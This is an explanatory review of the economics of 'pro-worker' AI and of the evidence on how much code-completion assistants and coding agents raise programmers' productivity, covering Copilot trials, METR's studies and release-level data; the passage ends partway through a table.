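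Augmentation in the ordinary sense includes labour-augmenting and expertise-levelling tools, so a lot of it isn't clearly good for workers as a group.

Acemoglu and colleagues also imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One directs untrained people so closely that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the job, which would make the mechanics' training almost worthless. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but it also helps beginners compete with experienced colleagues. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Only this one is unequivocally pro-worker, because almost nobody does that work yet, so nobody loses out. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that such tools may be rare.

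Their real examples show how much depends on the employer. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant that gives cleaners advice, such as how to remove a grease stain, and checks whether they have finished each job. Amazon uses an app called Flex to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two use much the same technology, and say they differ because one company wants to support its workers' autonomy and the other wants to control them. They don't know whether employers will eventually use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

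### Why might the market undersupply it?

If pro-worker tools make workers more productive, companies should want to buy them. Acemoglu and colleagues consider whether such tools are less feasible or less profitable, but they doubt that this explains everything. They suggest several market failures, in which profitable decisions may be bad for society.

The most interesting argument that augmentation is undervalued concerns rents, or pay above what workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose a company earns $100 million, and its specialists receive $60 million of it because they are so hard to replace. Automation might reduce the total to $90 million after the cost of the machines, but cut the specialists' share to $40 million. The owners would then get $50 million instead of $40 million, so they would profit from automation even though it made the company less productive. Acemoglu and Restrepo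 found evidence that firms target automation at tasks with high rents.

Developers also have incentives to favor automation. Leading AI companies already know how to build and sell automation software, and start-ups often hope to sell their products, or themselves, to these companies. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology that sees the field's highest goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as machines that exceed all human capabilities. Acemoglu told Axios that there were other visions, in which AI would complement people, but that "the AI community never got on board with them" (*Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI*, 2026).

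Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policy directions, the most concrete of which involve public spending and tax. The American government pays for 43 per cent of health care and 92 per cent of school education, so it could buy AI tools that help nurses and teachers do more. It could also tax hiring and training at the same rate as investment in equipment and software. They also propose funding research on human-AI collaboration, enforcing competition law against dominant AI companies, giving workers more say in how employers use AI, and protecting workers whose expertise companies use as training data. Finally, they would relax occupational licensing so that nurse practitioners with AI tools could do some work the law now reserves for doctors.

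### One worker's automation is another's augmentation

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one person's skill can augment everybody who lacks it. Since 1865, London taxi drivers have had to pass a test of the city's streets called the Knowledge, and most study for three or four years. Phones can now find the best route for free. This has automated the drivers' rarest skill, and taxi drivers' wages have fallen, but it has also allowed far more people who could already drive to earn money through Uber and Lyft.

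Agrawal and colleagues describe this with a model in which every unit of output requires two tasks, in this case navigation and driving. A small example shows how it works:

- One driver knows the streets and two don't. Each of them has two hours to work and could earn 0.3 an hour elsewhere, or 0.6 in total.
- Without AI, only the driver who knows the streets is worth hiring. One hour of navigation and one hour of driving produce one unit, for which the driver receives between 0.6 and 1.
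- With AI navigation, all three can spend both hours driving. They would produce two units each, but separating the tasks wastes a quarter of that and leaves 1.5. The AI costs 0.2 per unit, or 0.3 for each driver, so 1.2 is left to pay the driver.

In general, each worker receives 2(1 − *β*)(1 − *c*), where *β* is the fraction lost by separating the tasks and *c* is the cost of the AI per unit. In this example, the two drivers who don't know the streets double their pay, and the gap between them and the third driver disappears. Agrawal and colleagues call this a Turing Transformation. If all the available workers already knew the streets, AI would not open the job to anyone new. Wages could then fall if the AI was expensive or separating the tasks was wasteful, which would be a Turing Trap.

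The model is useful, but it leaves out two things that matter for real drivers. Fares in the model don't fall as more cars come onto the road, which is why even the driver who knew the streets is better off in the example. Workers also keep everything that remains after paying for the AI. If one company owned the AI and charged 0.6 per unit, each driver who didn't know the streets would be back to earning 0.6. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the owners of AI might have enough market power to capture the gains.

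Acemoglu and colleagues also discuss ride-hailing, but decline to call it pro-worker. They write that the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 60 per cent between 2000 and 2018, although the counts in their endnote, 288,971 and 780,371, amount to a rise of 170 per cent. Over the same period, drivers' average annual earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the economy-wide average, though part-time drivers probably explain some of this fall. The two groups of economists mostly agree about what happened, but disagree about whether new opportunities for many people with few alternatives outweigh losses for a smaller number of established drivers.

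### Is "pro-worker" a clear enough goal?

Gans returned to the subject in 2026 and sharply criticized the pro-worker paper, arguing that its definition contains a paradox. Expanding workers' capabilities makes expertise less scarce, but expertise usually has to be scarce to become more valuable. Education has the same effect as an expertise-levelling technology. Universal schooling took away the large advantage that people who could read and write had when few others could, yet nobody concludes that it is bad for workers.

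This is a strong objection to using the definition to sort tools. Acemoglu and colleagues could answer that they call expertise-levelling technologies ambiguous rather than harmful. That is fair, but it doesn't help an official decide which tools to fund, since most useful tools fall into the ambiguous categories.

Gans also says that nobody has clearly identified what the market is failing to price. Economists could point to the cost of pollution from fossil fuels, but for AI he sees a "laundry list" of agreeable policies with no obvious connection to any cause. That criticism fits several of the nine policies, such as building AI expertise in government. But the argument about rents describes a real market failure, and taxing labour and capital equally would remove a specific distortion.

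The dispute became more public in July 2026, when Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and two others organised a short statement calling for institutions to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists 16 Nobel laureates among more than 200 initial signatories. Agrawal had previously argued in *The Turing Transformation* that the distinction between automation and augmentation was misleading, but the statement is broad enough to fit both views. The economist John Cochrane replied that he was glad no policymaker had decided to steer the development of the steam engine, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

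The economics writer Noah Smith explained why he hadn't signed in a post on the blog Noahpinion, *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*. He thinks steering is basically impossible because inventors don't know how businesses will use their inventions, especially general-purpose ones. In 1765, James Watt couldn't have predicted most uses of steam power. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of human radiologists, but hiring and pay in radiology boomed. Smith also asks who would do the steering, and expects that any panel of experts would hand out rewards and punishments more or less at random.

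Smith's objection is stronger against officials approving or rejecting particular kinds of AI than against general incentives. In a footnote to *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson concedes that complements and substitutes can be hard to distinguish in practice, and says this is part of the appeal of tax incentives and training, which leave the market to find tools that augment people. A government can tax labour and capital equally without forecasting a technology's effects. Choosing which AI tools to buy for schools does require a forecast, though a school can test a tool before spending much on it. According to The Hamilton Project, Autor said at an event for the pro-worker paper that "we should be steering it modestly".

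### Is augmentation underfunded?

Acemoglu and colleagues say that "no authoritative estimates exist" of how AI effort is divided, and they rely on anecdotal evidence that much of it goes into automation and AGI. In the abstract of the Hamilton Project version of their paper, they say that market failures lead to systematic underinvestment in pro-worker AI, but in the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they say only that these failures "may lead to" it.

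Better accounting might not settle the question. A company trains a large language model once, and its customers then use it both to assist people and to replace them, so there is no obvious way to divide the cost of training between the two uses. Kulveit and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that 52 per cent of tasks are augmenting, but such figures measure how people use a model rather than how much is invested. Even a reliable total for spending on augmentation would not show whether it was too small, because that depends on what more spending would achieve.

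There is better support for the narrower claim that researchers have neglected ways of testing how well people and AI work together. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes its own tests of this kind, called centaur evaluations, as still in preparation. American tax law also favours capital over labour. Together, these facts make it plausible that augmentation gets too little investment, but nobody has measured any shortfall.

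### Would it create more value?

The best historical evidence concerns new kinds of work. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate by Autor and others that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that didn't exist in 1940. According to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), the same research also found that labour-augmenting innovations create substantial new work. So it seems right that the greatest long-term gains come from doing new things.

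But automation can lead to new things too. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute blog post, gives the example of GPS, which replaced map-reading and then helped launch ride-hailing and delivery apps. The evidence on rents suggests that some automation pays owners without producing much extra value, but it doesn't show how common this is. None of these studies compares what an extra dollar produces when spent on augmentation and when spent on automation.

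### Would it spread income more evenly?

Between 1981 and 2016, labour's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74 to 46 per cent, a decline that Acemoglu and colleagues associate with automation. But for most of the twentieth century, new tasks helped sustain demand for labour as machines took over old ones. This supports the view that automation without enough new work moves income from workers to owners.

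The evidence that augmentation spreads income among workers is much weaker. Personal computers grew out of Engelbart's work on augmentation, and the internet mostly did things that people couldn't do before. Yet Agrawal and colleagues cite research finding that both technologies helped highly educated people most, and that computers displaced many middle-income clerical and manufacturing workers. They add that some people would call computers automation, and they take this as further evidence that the labels are unreliable.

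New tasks don't always help the people who need them. Acemoglu and colleagues note that after 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required far more education. The technologies they class as unambiguously pro-worker can therefore raise the total demand for expertise and still leave out workers without degrees.

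Some AI tools do help people who start with a disadvantage. In a study of call centres by Brynjolfsson and others, AI suggestions helped the least productive workers most and the best workers very little. In China, a delivery company added a tool that converts speech to text and back so that couriers with hearing impairments could phone customers. The tool closed the gap between their reviews and other couriers' reviews. Agrawal and colleagues classify the call-centre tool as automation, because the AI does something skilled workers already did. To predict who gains from a tool, it seems more useful to ask whose skills it replaces or extends than whether it counts as augmentation.

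Employment figures don't yet resolve the disagreement. Smith points out that employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 are about the same as before ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reports that, in payroll data from Brynjolfsson's research, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations is shrinking by more than 4 per cent a year. Both can be true, since losses in some occupations can be too small to affect the national rate, or gains elsewhere can offset them. Neither figure separates workers who received an AI assistant from workers whose employer automated their tasks.

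## How do code-completion assistants work, and how much do they help?

A code-completion assistant suggests the next piece of code while a programmer types, and the programmer can accept the suggestion or ignore it. Programming is a good place to measure how much this helps, because software companies keep detailed records of who finished what and when. Researchers have also run several randomized trials of the same product, GitHub Copilot. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary which hosts much of the world's code, developed Copilot with the AI company OpenAI and opened it to the public in June 2022.

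### From a pause to a suggestion

Suppose a programmer at an online shop needs a function, a named piece of code that does one job, to add up the prices in a customer's basket. With the 2022 version of Copilot that Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) describe in *Reading Between the Lines*, the work goes like this:

1. The programmer types the function's name, "basket_total", and pauses.
2. The editor, the program in which the programmer writes code, sends some of the code near the cursor to a language model.
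3. The model predicts what is likely to come next. This might be the rest of the line or the whole function.
4. The suggestion appears in grey after the cursor. It isn't part of the program yet.
5. The programmer presses Tab to accept the suggestion, keeps typing to reject it, or looks through a few alternatives. Once accepted, the code can be edited like any other.

The loop starts again at the next pause. Programmers can steer the suggestions by writing a comment, a note in ordinary language that has no effect when the program runs. A comment such as "leave out items that are out of stock" makes the assistant more likely to suggest suitable code.

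Likely code isn't always correct. The model might produce a line that adds up the prices without multiplying each by the quantity ordered. The line would look fine and the program would run, so the shop would undercharge people until somebody noticed.

### Is the interruption worth it?

Copilot offers suggestions whether or not the programmer wants one, and reading them takes time. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, work out how likely a programmer must be to accept a suggestion before it is worth showing:

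*break-even chance = (time to read it + time spent waiting for it) ÷ (time to write the code by hand − time to fix an accepted suggestion)*

Suppose, for illustration, that a suggestion appears instantly and takes 2 seconds to read. Accepting it saves 10 seconds of writing but adds 1 second of fixing, so it saves 9 seconds, not counting the reading time. The tool then saves time overall only if the programmer accepts more than 2 ÷ 9, or about 22 per cent, of its suggestions. Reading 100 suggestions takes 200 seconds, so a programmer who accepts 30 of them saves 270 seconds and gains 70 overall, while one who accepts 15 saves 135 and loses 65. If the programmer also has to wait a second for each suggestion, the break-even point rises to about 33 per cent.

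Real acceptance rates are close to these figures. Mozannar and colleagues analysed the records of 535 Microsoft programmers, who accepted about a fifth of suggestions. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) reports an average of 30 per cent from GitHub's own usage data. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) found that developers at the software company ZoomInfo accepted 33 per cent of suggestions but only 20 per cent of the suggested lines, so they must have tended to accept shorter suggestions.

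Nobody knows the real values of the other terms in the formula, so we can't conclude that the Microsoft programmers were losing time. Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict how long programmers would spend checking each suggestion, and did little better than guessing the median every time. Programmers also often type past a suggestion without stopping to read it, which must take less than two seconds.

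The 2022 study by the same researchers measured the interruptions more directly. They gave 21 programmers a short task with Copilot, then had them watch a recording of their screen and label what they were doing at each moment. On average, participants spent 22.4 per cent of the session checking suggestions and only about 14 per cent writing new code. They spent just over half of the session on activities that exist only because of Copilot, such as checking suggestions, waiting for them, wording prompts and fixing accepted code. That time may not have been wasted, since reading a function can be quicker than writing one, but the study can't show whether it was because nobody did the tasks without Copilot.

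Participants sometimes accepted a suggestion before checking it, either to see it in the editor's normal colours or to find out what Copilot would suggest next. They later edited 53 per cent of these suggestions, compared with 18 per cent of those they had checked first. Programmers who accept a suggestion therefore haven't always judged the code to be good.

Acceptance is also a bad target for developers of these tools. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict which suggestions programmers would accept, then used it to rank shortened versions of correct answers to 164 programming problems. When the model was given the start of an answer, the version it ranked highest covered no more than a fifth of the full answer for more than 60 problems, and was a single word or symbol for at least 40. A tool built to maximise acceptance could therefore end up suggesting fragments such as "return",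 which are easy to accept but save almost no work.

There are better ways to make suggestions less disruptive. Mozannar and colleagues calculated that a filter could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions in their records. Programmers had rejected about 95 per cent of that quarter. GitHub has since added a simpler filter to Copilot. *R-U-SURE?* (2023) presents a method for deciding where to cut a suggestion off, since long suggestions speed programmers up when correct but slow them down when wrong. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026) proposes leaving a marked blank wherever the model's prediction is too uncertain, on the assumption that filling in a blank takes less effort than finding and deleting a mistake.

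Whether programmers accept a suggestion also depends on what they are doing. A model that predicted acceptance from the code and the suggestion was right 62 per cent of the time. Adding the participants' own labels for what they were doing raised this to 84 per cent. A suggestion that is welcome when a programmer is waiting for it can be a nuisance when they are thinking about something else, and an editor can't easily detect which is the case.

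### What counts as finished work?

Counting seconds per suggestion doesn't show whether programmers get more done. Most trials use larger units, which come from the software that teams use to keep track of changes:

- A *commit* is a saved set of changes to the code, usually with a short note explaining them.
- A *pull request* asks colleagues to review one or more commits and merge them into the project's shared code.
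- A *release* is a version of the software that its makers deliver to users.

The shop's programmer might make three commits while writing and correcting the basket function, then put them into one pull request. Customers get the new function in the next release, perhaps along with 20 other pull requests. An assistant can increase the number of commits without increasing the number of pull requests, or increase both without making releases more frequent.

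### One task, in less than half the time

The best-known trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), avoided these units by giving everyone the same job. In May and June 2022, Peng and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan, to write a simple HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages, in JavaScript. They randomly gave 45 of the programmers access to Copilot. The other 50 worked without it but could search the internet as usual. The researchers timed each programmer until their program passed 12 automatic tests.

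Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the group without it took 161, a 55.8 per cent reduction in time (95 per cent confidence interval: 21 to 89 per cent). The Copilot group therefore worked at more than twice the speed, although people often describe the result as "55.8 per cent faster". Less experienced programmers seemed to benefit more, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

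The effect is large, but the task was unusually favourable to the tool. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that the model had probably learned from many similar servers, and that most programming isn't much like writing a small program from scratch to pass visible tests. Peng and colleagues also didn't measure code quality. They paid $160 to anyone who finished within half an hour and $20 to anyone who took more than two and a half hours, which gave participants a good reason to hurry and little reason to write maintainable code.

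Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot. That is a reason to look at other studies, which generally found smaller benefits. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that later studies of broader populations have all found smaller effects. In a randomized trial at Google, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), developers with AI were about 21 per cent faster on a task resembling their normal work. A small laboratory study by Vaithilingam and colleagues, which Mozannar and colleagues cite, found no significant difference in speed among 24 participants, though they clearly preferred having Copilot.

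### Three company trials

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied programmers doing their ordinary jobs. They combined three trials that companies had run to decide whether to adopt Copilot:

| Company | Developers | Dates | What the company randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746, mostly in the United States | September 2022 to April 2023 | Who got access |
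| Accenture | 320, in Southeast Asia | July to December 2023 | Who got access |
| An unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | When each team got access |

In the combined analysis of 4,867 of these developers, those who used Copilot completed 26.08 per cent more pull requests a week. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate is likely to vary by chance, was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 46 per cent. Copilot users also made 13.55 per cent more commits (standard error 10.0), though this difference could easily be due to chance. They ran 38.38 per cent more builds, which turn code into a program that can run (standard error 12.55).

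The estimate is imprecise, even with thousands of developers, partly because programmers' output varies enormously from week to week. Microsoft developers completed no pull requests in about 63 per cent of the weeks recorded, and one reason is that senior staff often write little code.

Another reason is that many people who could have used Copilot didn't. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5 per cent of the people with access signed up. Two reminder emails in February raised this to 42.5 per cent. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on users from the effect of access. As a made-up example, if access increased a group's output by 10 per cent, but only 40 per cent of the group used the tool and access did nothing for the others, the effect on each user would be 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25 per cent. This standard method magnifies the noise along with the effect. Microsoft then ended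 its trial early because people in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted them too.

Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it. This fits Peng and colleagues' result and the call-centre study in which AI suggestions mainly helped the least productive workers.

The main weakness is that the study counts pull requests, which can vary in size. Suppose a developer without Copilot finishes four pull requests of 100 lines each, and a developer with Copilot divides the same work into five pull requests of 80 lines. The second developer's count is 25 per cent higher for the same amount of work. Becker and colleagues raise this problem about several field experiments, including this one. Randomization doesn't solve it, because the tool itself might change how people divide their work. Cui and colleagues reply that a company's norms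 are likely to keep the usual size of its pull requests fairly stable, which seems reasonable for trials that lasted only a few months. Still, they have no direct measure of how useful the extra pull requests were.

This is probably the best evidence on code completion in particular, because it comes from real jobs and the Copilot of 2022 and 2023 was essentially an autocomplete tool. The gain is probably real, but the data are consistent with anything from a slight gain to a very large one. Using records from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but that the gains did not fully carry through to software output.

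### Slower on familiar code

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025 that avoided the problem with pull requests. Becker and colleagues asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks that needed doing on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and contribute to. They then tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the programmer could use AI. Because the tasks were listed first, AI couldn't increase the count by splitting a task into smaller pieces. The 246 tasks averaged about two hours each, and METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

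These programmers knew their projects extremely well, having worked on them for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. When the programmers could use AI, they took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The raw difference was 34 per cent, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the 19 per cent figure corrects for this.

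This trial measured the combined effect of several AI tools, not of code completion alone. The programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with autocomplete, a chat window and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. They used the chat or agent features in most of the tasks where AI was allowed. Where it wasn't allowed, they had to turn off language-model autocomplete too. It is quite possible that autocomplete helped while the other features took more time than they saved.

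Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew the code so well that it could add little. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how things were done there. It was also unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its outputs, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. In the recordings that the researchers labelled, programmers spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing or cleaning up AI output and 4 per cent waiting for it. The researchers caution that they had too little data to be confident about any single explanation.

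The trial was also small, and its participants were unusual. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that if the effect varied between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics, a repeat could find that tasks took anywhere from 55 per cent less time with AI to 193 per cent more. It estimates a 66 to 79 per cent probability that AI slowed people down on average. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising, and thought AI could substantially speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

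### Why did it feel faster?

The programmers in METR's trial did not realise that AI was slowing them down. Beforehand, they predicted that it would reduce their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20 per cent. It had actually increased their time by 19 per cent. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39 per cent reduction and machine-learning researchers 38 per cent.

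One possible explanation is that people confuse ease with speed. Some of the programmers said working with AI took less effort, and they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but Becker and colleagues were unsure how much this mattered.

Peng and colleagues' freelancers, by contrast, underestimated Copilot's effect. They guessed that it had increased their productivity by 35 per cent, when it had cut their time by 55.8 per cent. The programmers in the control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, also guessed 35 per cent on average. In METR's trial, too, many hours of working with AI barely changed the programmers' estimates. People seem to report mostly what they expected before they started, which would explain why they err in both directions.

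This makes surveys hard to trust. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more *value* they produced were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The two can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, even though the project didn't need one.

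Seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change in value. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

### When programmers won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become popular. It used much the same method as the first, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new programmers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less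 to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR (2026) thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing from the data. More programmers than before declined to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without AI. One participant compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some people. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

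Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, six would take 95 minutes and four would take 20, so the total would fall from 1,000 minutes to 650, a saving of 35 per cent. If the programmer keeps the four tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5 per cent.

Some programmers also didn't finish tasks they had submitted when the coin toss ruled out using AI, and one finished none of these. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. People who used agents also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they often did something else while an agent was running.

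METR is probably right about the direction of the bias. The interviews support it, and people had little apparent reason to hold back the tasks on which AI was useless. But the data don't show how large the missing gain is, and METR calls them "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025. Some programmers also said that the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI, and some had started choosing different kinds of tasks, so the time saved might overstate or understate the gain in value.

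One way around the refusals is to let everybody use AI, as METR did in the pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026). All participants tried to speed up the same script for training an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and allowed eight hours of active work. The Fable 5 group needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

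Like Peng and colleagues' trial, this design gives participants a fixed task, so they can't hold back the jobs that suit AI best. But it also shows how people do on only one job. Because everyone in the pilot used AI, it measures the difference between two AI models rather than the gain over working without AI.

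## Do agents deliver more finished work than assistants?

Programmers who use coding agents produce far more code than those who only use code completion, and somewhat more finished software. Most of the evidence comes from records of programmers' work before and after they adopted each tool. METR's randomized trials of agents were small, and programmers kept some of the tasks best suited to agents out of the second one.

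An interactive coding agent writes and edits code while a programmer watches and steers. If the online shop's programmer asks one to add discount codes to the basket, it finds the relevant files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. An autonomous coding agent does the same job on a remote computer while the programmer does something else, then hands over a finished pull request. Some products, including Claude Code and Codex, can work either way.

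### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared all three kinds of tool using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They combined public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's internal data on who used Copilot. They identified users of other companies' tools from traces in public projects, such as the configuration file that Claude Code reads when it starts.

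They paired each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier who had never visibly used any of these tools. For example, they might compare someone who started using Claude Code on 10 June 2025 with someone who made a pull request on 10 June 2024 and had made about as many commits in the preceding 11 weeks. They chose the earlier year because a developer with no visible AI use in 2025 might have been using AI privately.

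The table shows how much more adopters produced than their matched developers 21 to 30 weeks after starting. The last column sums the effects of the three tools.

| Measure | Code completion | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total with all tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
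| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | 1.3 times |

Commits rise by about 40 per cent with code completion, 140 per cent with interactive agents added, and 180 per cent with autonomous agents added as well. Releases rise by only about 30 per cent, which is the sum of the effects of completion and interactive agents. Demirer and colleagues did not estimate a separate effect for autonomous agents because these can't publish releases themselves. However, many people in the interactive group also used autonomous agents, so the 20 per cent estimated for interactive agents may include some of what autonomous agents contributed.

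Interactive agents therefore seem to have about twice the effect of code completion on releases. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 2 to 18 per cent for completion and 15 to 25 per cent for interactive agents, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The estimates also come from different groups of people, one that adopted completion in 2022 and another that adopted agents in 2025. Among agent users, releases rose by 29 per cent for those using Claude Code, but hardly at all for those using Codex or Copilot's interactive agent. This might be because Claude Code is better, or because more capable developers chose it.

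### How far can we trust these figures?

The developers chose when to adopt each tool, and people often try new tools when they are about to do a lot of work, which could make a useless tool look effective. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different computers. Adopters of both became much busier at first, but most of the increase disappeared within about five weeks. GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which might really make people more productive, had a lasting effect of about 23 per cent, while the effect of interactive agents was 109 per cent.

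Two other checks support the estimates. Adopters and their matched developers followed similar trends before adoption. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect also rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, which a burst of enthusiasm in the spring wouldn't explain. Demirer and colleagues consider their result for code completion consistent with the company trials of Copilot, but the match is loose. They found that pull requests rose 11 per cent and commits 36 per cent, while the trials found rises of 26 and 14 per cent, both with wide margins of error.

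The increase in coding is probably real, but the percentages are easy to misread because Demirer and colleagues averaged each developer's percentage change. If a hobbyist goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and a professional goes from 50 to 55, the average gain is 55 per cent, but their combined output rises only 13 per cent, from 52 to 59. This matters because less active developers gained more, with interactive agents raising commits by 217 per cent in the least active quarter of developers and 62 per cent in the most active quarter.

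Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, since agents tend to write long-winded code. This could explain some of the 741 per cent, but it is less likely to explain the gap between commits and releases, because a commit with more lines still counts as one commit.

The 20 per cent estimate for releases excludes most of the sample. Demirer and colleagues had to leave out everyone who had published no releases in the 11 weeks before adoption, because nobody can calculate a percentage change from zero. The estimate therefore misses people who first finished and published a program with an agent's help. If agents mainly help such people, the estimate is too low.

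### New apps, but not more users

App stores include first-time developers, so they fill part of this gap. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four of them:

- Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026.
- Google Play had been declining for years and reached about 42,000 a month in January 2025. It then recovered to about 60,000 by the middle of 2026.
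- The Chrome Web Store went from about 5,000 new browser extensions a month in 2023 to 13,000 by the middle of 2026, though the rise began before agents were common.
- SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

The new apps did not attract more use in total. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months and found no increase in any of the stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

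One explanation is that many of the extra apps aren't very good. Another is that they are as good as earlier ones, but people have limited time to find and use apps. The data don't show which explanation is right. The data also understate the value of an app that somebody builds for their own family, which might be very useful to four people and never receive a rating.

### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which software passes through six stages, from lines of code to releases. Every stage after the first combines the output of the stage before it with new effort, such as checking that several commits work together. AI can contribute to a stage in two ways:

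- It can make the person more productive. Code completion does this at the first stage, where each hour of a programmer's effort produces more lines.
- It can produce the output itself and leave a person to review it. Interactive agents do this for lines and files, and autonomous agents also do it for commits and pull requests.

In the second case, unreviewed work is useless, so the usable output is the smaller of two quantities:

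*usable output = min(what the agent produces, hours of review × amount a person can review per hour)*

Suppose an agent produces 40 pull requests a week, and the shop's programmer has five hours to review them and can check three an hour. Only 15 can be reviewed and used, so an agent that wrote 80 would be no more helpful. If a better agent wrote code clear enough for the programmer to check eight pull requests an hour, all 40 would be usable. If its work needed no review, the stage would be fully automated.

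The two channels have much the same mathematical effect. Apart from the cost of running the agent, a person gets the same output from a tool that triples how much they can write as from an agent whose work they can review in a third of the time it would take them to write it. Demirer and colleagues therefore call the distinction "largely semantic" for measuring productivity at a single stage, although programmers spend their day very differently in the two cases.

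Later stages then limit how much the extra code is worth. The size of the limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. When it is near zero, each input is of little use without the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 for software. With that value, and equal weights for code and people, a single stage looks like this:

*Y = (0.5 X⁻³ + 0.5 H⁻³)^(−1/3)*

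*Y* is finished output, *X* is the code supplied and *H* is human effort. The elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent, (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If *X* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. If an agent doubles the code and human effort stays the same, the sum in brackets is 0.5 ÷ 8 + 0.5 = 0.5625. Output is therefore 1 divided by the cube root of 0.5625, or 1.21.

| Code supplied (*X*) | Human effort (*H*) | Finished output (*Y*) |
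|---|---|---|
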